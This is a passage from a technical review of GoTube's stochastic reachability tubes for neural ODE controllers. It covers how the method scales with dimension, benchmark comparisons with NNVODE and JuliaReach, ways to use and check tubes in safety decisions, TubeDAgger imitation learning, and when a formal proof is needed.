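Theory also suggests that long horizons are difficult for any method. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies neural ODEs with only five dimensions and piecewise-linear right-hand sides. It proves that deciding whether some discretised trajectory reaches a target region within T steps is NP-complete when running time is measured relative to T. With no limit on T, the problem is undecidable. Unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms, no sampling method whose running time grows linearly with the horizon can reliably solve the T-step problem for every such system.

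The result doesn't rule out GoTube's tubes, because a tube only has to enclose the reachable set and may touch a target that no trajectory reaches. The result also concerns the worst case, and its proof doesn't cover smooth activation functions such as tanh, which the benchmark controllers use.

### Larger models and smaller tightness factors

The evidence for scaling in dimension is much weaker than for scaling in time. The largest model Gruenbacher and colleagues report for GoTube is a continuous-time recurrent network with a 16-dimensional state, trained on data to produce oscillations. They describe it as twice as large as existing benchmarks because the cart-pole's network has eight neurons. But the complete cart-pole system has 12 dimensions, and the quadcopter benchmark that LRT-NG completed two years earlier has 17, one more than GoTube's largest.

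The volume for the 16-dimensional model is also uncertain. The text of the conference paper gives 2.1 × 10⁻³, while a figure caption gives 2.1 × 10⁻³⁸. Gruenbacher and colleagues' December 2021 preprint gives only the second value, so the 8 is probably missing from the exponent in the text. The two values correspond to radii of 0.74 and 0.0048. A tube of radius 0.74 would be almost useless for neurons whose activity stays between about −1 and 1, whereas one of radius 0.0048 could be quite informative.

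Gruenbacher and colleagues measured how much longer the computation takes with a smaller μ, using this oscillating network and two others that control an unstable linear system and an inverted pendulum. They lifted the one-hour limit and used horizons of two seconds for the oscillating network and ten seconds for the two controlled systems. The longest runs took several hours for the linear system, about two and a half hours for the pendulum and over an hour for the oscillating network. The quickest settings gave volumes up to roughly 400 times the smallest for the linear system and up to roughly 80 times for the other two.

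In 16 dimensions, a tube with 80 times the volume of another has a radius only about 31% larger. A user who needs a quick first answer from such a model can therefore accept a large μ without making the tube much wider.

If the caps were near their minimum size, the modest running times would be hard to reconcile with the coverage formula. In 16 dimensions, for instance, reducing μ from 1.45 to 1.1 would require about six billion times as many samples. Most caps in these runs must have been much larger than the minimum, as in the neural cart-pole runs, so the same doubts about the confidence level apply.

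Gruenbacher and colleagues acknowledge that the computation GoTube needs grows exponentially with the dimension. They suggest faster approximate solvers and compressed models as remedies, but these would reduce only the computation per simulation, not the number of samples that a given dimension requires.

Dimension alone doesn't determine how hard a system is to analyze with deterministic tools either. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used NNVODE to check image classifiers that contain a linear neural ODE with up to 2,704 state variables. The largest classifier took between 4 and 29 minutes per image on average, depending on the perturbation. Their randomly generated nonlinear neural ODEs had at most five state variables, yet one took 20 minutes. A linear flow maps a simple set to another simple set, so the tool can track the set without accumulating much error.

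### GoTube in other hands

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also compared GoTube with NNVODE and JuliaReach, and judged it much less favourably than its developers did. They used γ = 0.01, batches of 1,000 samples and μ = 1.5. The table gives some of their computing times in seconds.

| System | Horizon | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, initial radius 0.01 | 10 s | 106 | 59 | 47 |
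| Fixed-point attractor | 10 s | 140 | 28 | 7.5 |
| Cart-pole | 1 s | 1,591 | 14 | 404 |
| Cart-pole | 2 s | 3,066 | 36 | 835 |

GoTube was the slowest of the three on every system in the table. In most cases it also produced the largest regions, and the difference grew with the complexity of the model. On a linear version of the spiral, it returned no result. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely cause is the formula for the cap radius, which breaks down in linear systems because Δλ is zero.

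The test put GoTube at a disadvantage in two ways. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report using a desktop computer with an Intel Core i7 processor and mention no GPU, although GoTube relies on integrating many trajectories in parallel. They also chose μ = 1.5, which allows a radius 50% larger than necessary. With the same samples and μ = 1.1, the radius would have been 27% smaller. It is unclear whether a smaller radius would have changed the ranking, especially since a ball can poorly fit a set that the other tools describe with more flexible shapes.

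GoTube's own benchmark was biased the other way. It compared a program running on a GPU with tools that Gruenbacher and colleagues list as not parallel, and it did not include JuliaReach. The blow-ups at ten seconds therefore apply only to four particular tools. JuliaReach's two-second cart-pole tube was already twice as long as LRT-NG's longest in the GoTube comparison, and it is not known how much further JuliaReach could go.

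Deterministic tools have since begun to use GPUs too. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* compares its method on a GPU with two other deterministic tools that support GPUs, CROWN and immrax, using 128 random initial sets. A fair comparison with GoTube today would need to include such tools.

*TubeDAgger* applies GoTube to more complex machines, including simulated four-legged and humanoid robots. Computing a tube took between ten minutes and three hours on one GPU, depending on the number of dimensions. The test is not independent, because Neubauer co-wrote the paper. The experiments evaluate how well the tubes help train a controller, not whether they contain the reachable states.

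The settings make containment doubtful. The error probability is 0.2, so even the nominal confidence is only 80%. μ is 1.1 in the main text but 1.0 in the appendix's list of settings. With μ = 1.0, the tube's radius is the sample maximum, with no margin for trajectories that end farther away. Such a tube may still be good enough to recognise familiar states during training, but it would bound only the sampled trajectories, not everywhere the robot can go.

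## Using a tube to make a decision

A tube used for a safety check only has to be tight enough to stay clear of the unsafe states. The user can therefore start with a large tightness factor μ and reduce it only where the region touches unsafe states, as Gruenbacher and colleagues do in the SLR paper.

### Reducing μ step by step

In a fictional example, a controller must keep a pole's angle below 0.20 radians. At one of the listed times, the trajectory from the centre of the initial ball has the pole at 0.05 radians. The tube's region at that time is a Euclidean ball centred on that trajectory, so it contains no unsafe angles if its radius is below 0.15.

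| Attempt | μ | Samples so far | Sample maximum m̄ | Radius μm̄ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 0.120 | 0.180 | Touches the unsafe set |
| 2 | 1.2 | 20,000 | 0.128 | 0.154 | Touches the unsafe set |
| 3 | 1.1 | 200,000 | 0.131 | 0.144 | Clear |

The sample maximum from the first attempt can't be reused with μ = 1.2, because a smaller μ shrinks every cap and the existing samples no longer cover enough of the surface. Reusing it would give a radius of 0.144, which would look safe without enough samples to support it. The program has to draw more samples, and here the new ones end farther from the centre, so the second region still touches the unsafe set. The third region clears the unsafe set by about 0.006 radians.

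The user can avoid some of this trial and error. If D is the distance from the propagated centre to the unsafe set, the region is clear only when μ is below D/m̄. This ratio is 1.25 after the first attempt, so trying μ = 1.3 would be pointless.

The test for an ellipsoid is almost as simple. Suppose the region contains all x with ‖A(x − c)‖ ≤ r, and the safety limit is aᵀx < b. The region is clear exactly when

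r · ‖(A⁻¹)ᵀa‖ < b − aᵀc.

For the pole, the vector a has a 1 in the position of the angle and zeros elsewhere, and b is 0.20.

### Clear, unsafe or undecided

If the regions at all listed times are clear of unsafe states, the controller passes at the stated confidence level. However, the published stopping rule doesn't guarantee that level.

If a sampled trajectory has the pole at 0.203 radians, the controller fails and the user can stop sampling. One unsafe trajectory is enough to show this, without a confidence level. The user should still repeat the simulation with a stricter solver tolerance, since the angle is only 0.003 radians above the limit. A validated solver could prove the failure by enclosing that one trajectory, which is much easier than enclosing the whole ball. Both checks test only the model, and the real machine may behave differently.

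The check is undecided if the region touches the unsafe set but no sampled trajectory does. More samples and a smaller μ may settle it, but not always. Suppose one trajectory ends 0.16 from the centre because the cart has moved, while its pole is at a safe angle of 0.06 radians. A ball that contains this state has a radius of at least 0.16, so it reaches an unsafe angle of 0.21, and no μ above 1 can make the check pass.

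The user could switch to an ellipsoid or search for the largest angle directly. A direct search replaces the distance d(x) with the deviation in angle, aᵀ(χ(tj, x) − χ(tj, x0)). The argument for the caps still holds, because the angles of two states can't differ by more than the distance between the states.

Another option is to split the initial set and check each piece separately. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) does this with 10,000 cells of an emergency-braking benchmark, using a learned model in place of the camera. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The new procedure verified 6,536 cells and found failures in the other 3,464, but it spent about 1,030 of its 1,043 GPU-hours on the cells the earlier method had left undecided. On a version with colour images, 1,825 cells remained undecided after 550 GPU-hours, including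 1,822 that the procedure had not yet reached. An undecided result can therefore mean that a cell is hard to resolve or that the check is unfinished.

### Paying for repeated attempts

Each attempt with a smaller μ gives an unsafe controller another chance to pass. With an error probability of 0.05 per attempt, it can pass at least one of three attempts up to 15% of the time.

To keep the total error probability at 5%, the user can allow three attempts and give each one 0.05/3, or about 0.017. For caps of a fixed size, each attempt then takes about 1.4 times as many samples as a single attempt at 0.05. If there is no limit on attempts, the user can give the first attempt half of the total, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

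A pass-or-fail check doesn't also require dividing the error probability between time steps, because an unsafe controller passes only if the region at the unsafe time is wrong. But a user who wants to claim that all 50 regions of a tube contain their reachable sets has to allow for 150 possible errors, so each attempt gets an error probability of 0.05/150, or about 0.0003.

Dividing the error probability in this way is cautious because it assumes that errors never coincide. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives an idea of the effect. It combines statistical bounds on perception errors with Verisig, a tool that computes reachable sets for neural controllers. In an autonomous-racing test, the sets had 97.5% coverage against a target of 95%, probably because the method adds up the error probabilities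 of different parts of the state space.

A user can also treat the early attempts as experiments for choosing a suitable μ and shape, then fix both and run the program once more with entirely new samples. Only this last run adds to the total error probability. If its region touches the unsafe set, the result is undecided, and running the program again counts as a second attempt.

### Checking a clear tube

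Before relying on a clear tube, the user should try to show that it is wrong.

To check a tube, the user simulates trajectories from points on the surface of the initial ball that were not used to build the tube. If even one trajectory is confirmed to leave the tube, the tube misses reachable states. If none of the simulated trajectories leaves, the test gives a statistical bound on the fraction of all trajectories from the surface that could, but it does not prove that the tube contains them all.

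The distances are informative even if no trajectory escapes the tube. If μ is 1.1 and a new trajectory ends 5% beyond the old sample maximum, it has crossed half of the margin, and the search probably stopped too early.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses the hull of 4,096 simulated trajectories as the "true" reachable set when measuring how loose its tubes are. This is reasonable for an overapproximation, because any states the simulations miss only make the tube look looser than it is. For a stochastic tube, the simulations could miss the same states that the tube fails to contain, so the comparison would not reveal the failure.

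**A gradient search for an escape.** Random tests are weak in many dimensions. In the twelve-dimensional linear example, they would rarely reveal that GoTube's typical radius of 0.91 is too small. A search that moves each starting point towards larger distances does much better. The gradient of the distance is

g = Fᵀ AᵀA (χ(tj, x) − χ(tj, x0)) / d(x),

where F is the deformation gradient and A defines the metric. Each step moves x by ηg, where η is the step size, and then scales the result back to the surface of the ball:

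x_new = x0 + δ0 · v/‖v‖, with v = x − x0 + ηg.

In the linear example, a typical random starting point has a distance of 0.2. With η = 1, the first step increases the distance to 0.77 and the second to 0.94, which is outside the tube. This version also avoids the polar coordinates that may have caused vanishing gradients in SLR.

The user should start searches from the farthest samples, the samples with the largest stretching factors, and some random points. A second set of searches can use the gradient Fᵀa to increase the pole's angle instead of the distance. The second set looks for real safety failures, since a trajectory can leave the tube without being unsafe.

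*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) tests its enclosures of a robot's possible actions with both random points and a gradient search. Neither test found an action outside its enclosure in any of the 180 evaluations. Because the enclosures come with a proof of containment, the search is mainly a measure of how tight they are. For a GoTube result, failing to find a point outside the tube is only evidence that the tube might be correct.

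If the radii vary a lot between runs with different random seeds, the program is drawing too few samples. If one run finds a trajectory that ends outside another run's region, that region is wrong. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because they can all be wrong in the same way, as nearly all runs are in the linear example. The user also has to count every run, not just the ones that came out clear.

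**A finer time step** can reveal trajectories that become unsafe between two listed times. In the pole example, the region is clear by 0.006 radians. If the pole turns at 0.5 radians per second and the regions are 0.02 seconds apart, its angle can change by 0.01 radians in between, which is more than the clearance. Getting intermediate states of the existing trajectories from the solver is a quick way to look for such problems before computing more regions.

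The user can check for numerical error by repeating the simulations of the centre and, say, the 100 farthest samples with a stricter solver tolerance, 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻¹⁰. If the samples' distances from the centre change by an amount comparable to the clearance, the result depends on numerical error. It also helps to repeat the simulations with a different solver, because two runs of the same solver can share a fault.

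A deterministic tool can check the beginning of a stochastic tube, although the tube it proves usually blows up earlier. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) names CORA and Flow* as prominent deterministic tools and warns that a neural controller makes verification substantially harder. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* handles controllers that update their action at fixed intervals and hold it in between, including cases where a second neural network models the machine.

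If the proved region lies inside the stochastic one, the stochastic region is correct at that time. If the stochastic region lies inside the proved one, as often happens, it may still miss some reachable states, so the comparison does little to confirm it. On the neural ODE cart-pole, for example, LRT-NG's much wider tube could hardly confirm GoTube's. But if the proved tube avoids the unsafe set, the controller is safe over that horizon and the user no longer needs the stochastic tube there. A simulated trajectory outside the proved region would point to a software error, a numerical error or a mismatch between the simulated and verified models.

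Passing all six checks does not prove containment. Suppose one trillionth of the initial ball's surface leads to unsafe states after five seconds, and gradients elsewhere on the surface don't reveal it. A million fresh trajectories would have a one-in-a-million chance of hitting that region. New seeds would almost certainly miss it, and a finer time step or stricter tolerance would not help. A deterministic tool that blows up after two seconds would stop before the unsafe states appear.

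### A tube that decides when an expert takes over

Some uses of a tube don't require containment. *TubeDAgger*, which Julian Lemmel and colleagues published in October 2025, uses GoTube to train a robot controller by imitation. A novice policy controls the robot, and an expert policy takes over when the novice reaches unfamiliar states. The expert's actions become new training data.

Earlier methods use a separate "doubt" model to decide when to switch control between the novice and the expert. SafeDAgger trains this model to predict when the novice's action would differ too much from the expert's. LazyDAgger adds a second threshold so that control doesn't switch back and forth too often. TubeDAgger keeps the two thresholds but replaces the doubt model with a tube around the states the expert normally visits.

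At time t, the tube's region has centre c, radius r and metric A. The program measures the position of the robot's state s within it as

q = ‖A(s − c)‖/r,

so q = 1 is the edge of the tube. The expert takes over when q rises above an upper threshold β₊, and the novice gets control back when q falls below a lower threshold β₋. With β₊ = 0.8 and β₋ = 0.5, for example, the expert intervenes before the robot reaches the edge and stays in control until the robot is well inside.

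After a simple navigation task, Lemmel and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and compared it with LazyDAgger and EnsembleDAgger. EnsembleDAgger, which estimates the novice's uncertainty from several networks, used five times as many parameters. The table gives the mean number of times control switched before the novice could solve the task alone, with the median reward in brackets. Each figure comes from five runs.

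| Task | LazyDAgger | EnsembleDAgger | TubeDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 242 (8,013) | 220 (8,066) | 187 (7,740) |
| Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner | 536 (10,197) | 109 (10,790) | 84 (9,135) |
| Inverted double pendulum | 2,327 (8,651) | 0 (8,666) | 0 (9,360) |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,426 (1,000) | 284 (1,000) | 32 (1,000) |

TubeDAgger needed the fewest switches on three tasks and tied with EnsembleDAgger on the fourth. On the half-cheetah, its reward was 10% lower than LazyDAgger's and 15% lower than EnsembleDAgger's, and on the ant it was slightly lower than both, although Lemmel and colleagues say TubeDAgger maintained the same reward.

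The exact savings are uncertain. The appendix gives different numbers of switches for the same tasks, including 10 instead of 187 for TubeDAgger on the ant and 188 instead of 0 for EnsembleDAgger on the double pendulum. The number of switches also doesn't show how long the expert was in control. The appendix has a table of expert actions, but most entries are between 0 and 3.5, which can't be raw counts in runs with dozens of switches.

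These results depend on how well the tube works as a threshold, not on its containment guarantee. Lemmel and colleagues tried one version of the tube with β₊ = 1 and two lower thresholds. On the ant, β₋ = 0.8 gave a reward of about 8,000 and β₋ = 0.9 gave about −800. The tube was the same in both cases, so the guarantee can't explain the difference.

Multiplying the radius by β₊ also makes the tube's exact size less important. A radius that is 10% too small has the same effect as lowering both thresholds by 10%. The expert takes over a little too early, which wastes some of its time but does no harm. A tube that is too wide is worse here, because the novice can stray far from familiar states without correction. In a safety check, a tube that is too small is the more dangerous error.

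Lemmel and colleagues also propose a way to get a real safety guarantee. After training, the user would compute a second tube for the novice and check that it lies inside the expert's. They report no results for this, and it has two weaknesses. The guarantee requires a confidence level that covers the novice's whole tube, but GoTube's confidence level applies to one time step. And if the expert's tube includes unsafe states, a novice inside it could reach those states more often than the expert does.

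The method also has to identify which region belongs to the current moment, because a novice that performs the right movement half a second late may appear to be outside the tube. *CubeDAgger* (2025) argues more generally that methods of this kind can destabilise the robot, because switching between expert and novice causes abrupt changes in action. It combines several proposed actions instead of switching.

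Published applications of GoTube beyond TubeDAgger appear to be rare, so there is little evidence yet of how its tubes perform in practical decisions.

### When to insist on a proof

The strongest argument for a confidence-level tube is that deterministic tools often can't produce a tube, as Gruenbacher and colleagues found with four of them on the ten-second cart-pole tests. A proof also covers only the model, and an engineer may be less sure that the model matches the real system than that the tube contains the model's trajectories.

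Stochastic tubes can help screen designs even if their confidence level is badly wrong. Suppose 10% of a team's candidate controllers are unsafe, and the check passes 90% of the safe ones but also half of the unsafe ones. The unsafe share then falls from 10% of all candidates to about 5.8% of those that pass, and later tests can catch more of the bad designs. But passing this check alone is not enough to justify releasing a controller.

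Stochastic tubes are also useful for finding failures, since a counterexample found by the search is valid even if the tube's confidence level is wrong. They can be used to set run-time thresholds too, as in TubeDAgger, provided that a false alarm has minor consequences and another safeguard against an accident remains if an alarm is missed.

A controller whose failure could kill someone needs a proved enclosure if the tube is the main evidence of its safety. When a tube is wrong, the trajectories it misses are the ones that end farthest from the centre, which are often the most dangerous. An adversary can look for them, and a product that starts millions of times may eventually encounter them by chance. Doubts about the model add a second risk and don't make these errors acceptable, so the controller also needs separate evidence that the model matches the machine.

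Proofs are becoming available for more systems, though they are often hard to obtain. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) trains a neural network to represent a reachable set, then uses an automated solver to search for points where the network's error exceeds a chosen bound. If the solver finds one, training continues with 10% of the samples drawn from near that point. If the solver establishes that no such point exists, the bound is proved. The solver limits the size of the network because each added layer or neuron makes the formulas harder to check.

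If a proof is necessary but no tool can produce one, the user can shorten the horizon, shrink the initial ball or choose a controller that is easier to verify. The user can also add an independent safety system, such as a brake that engages at a fixed angle. The proof can then be limited to showing that the brake always acts in time, which may require a tube that covers a fraction of a second instead of ten seconds.
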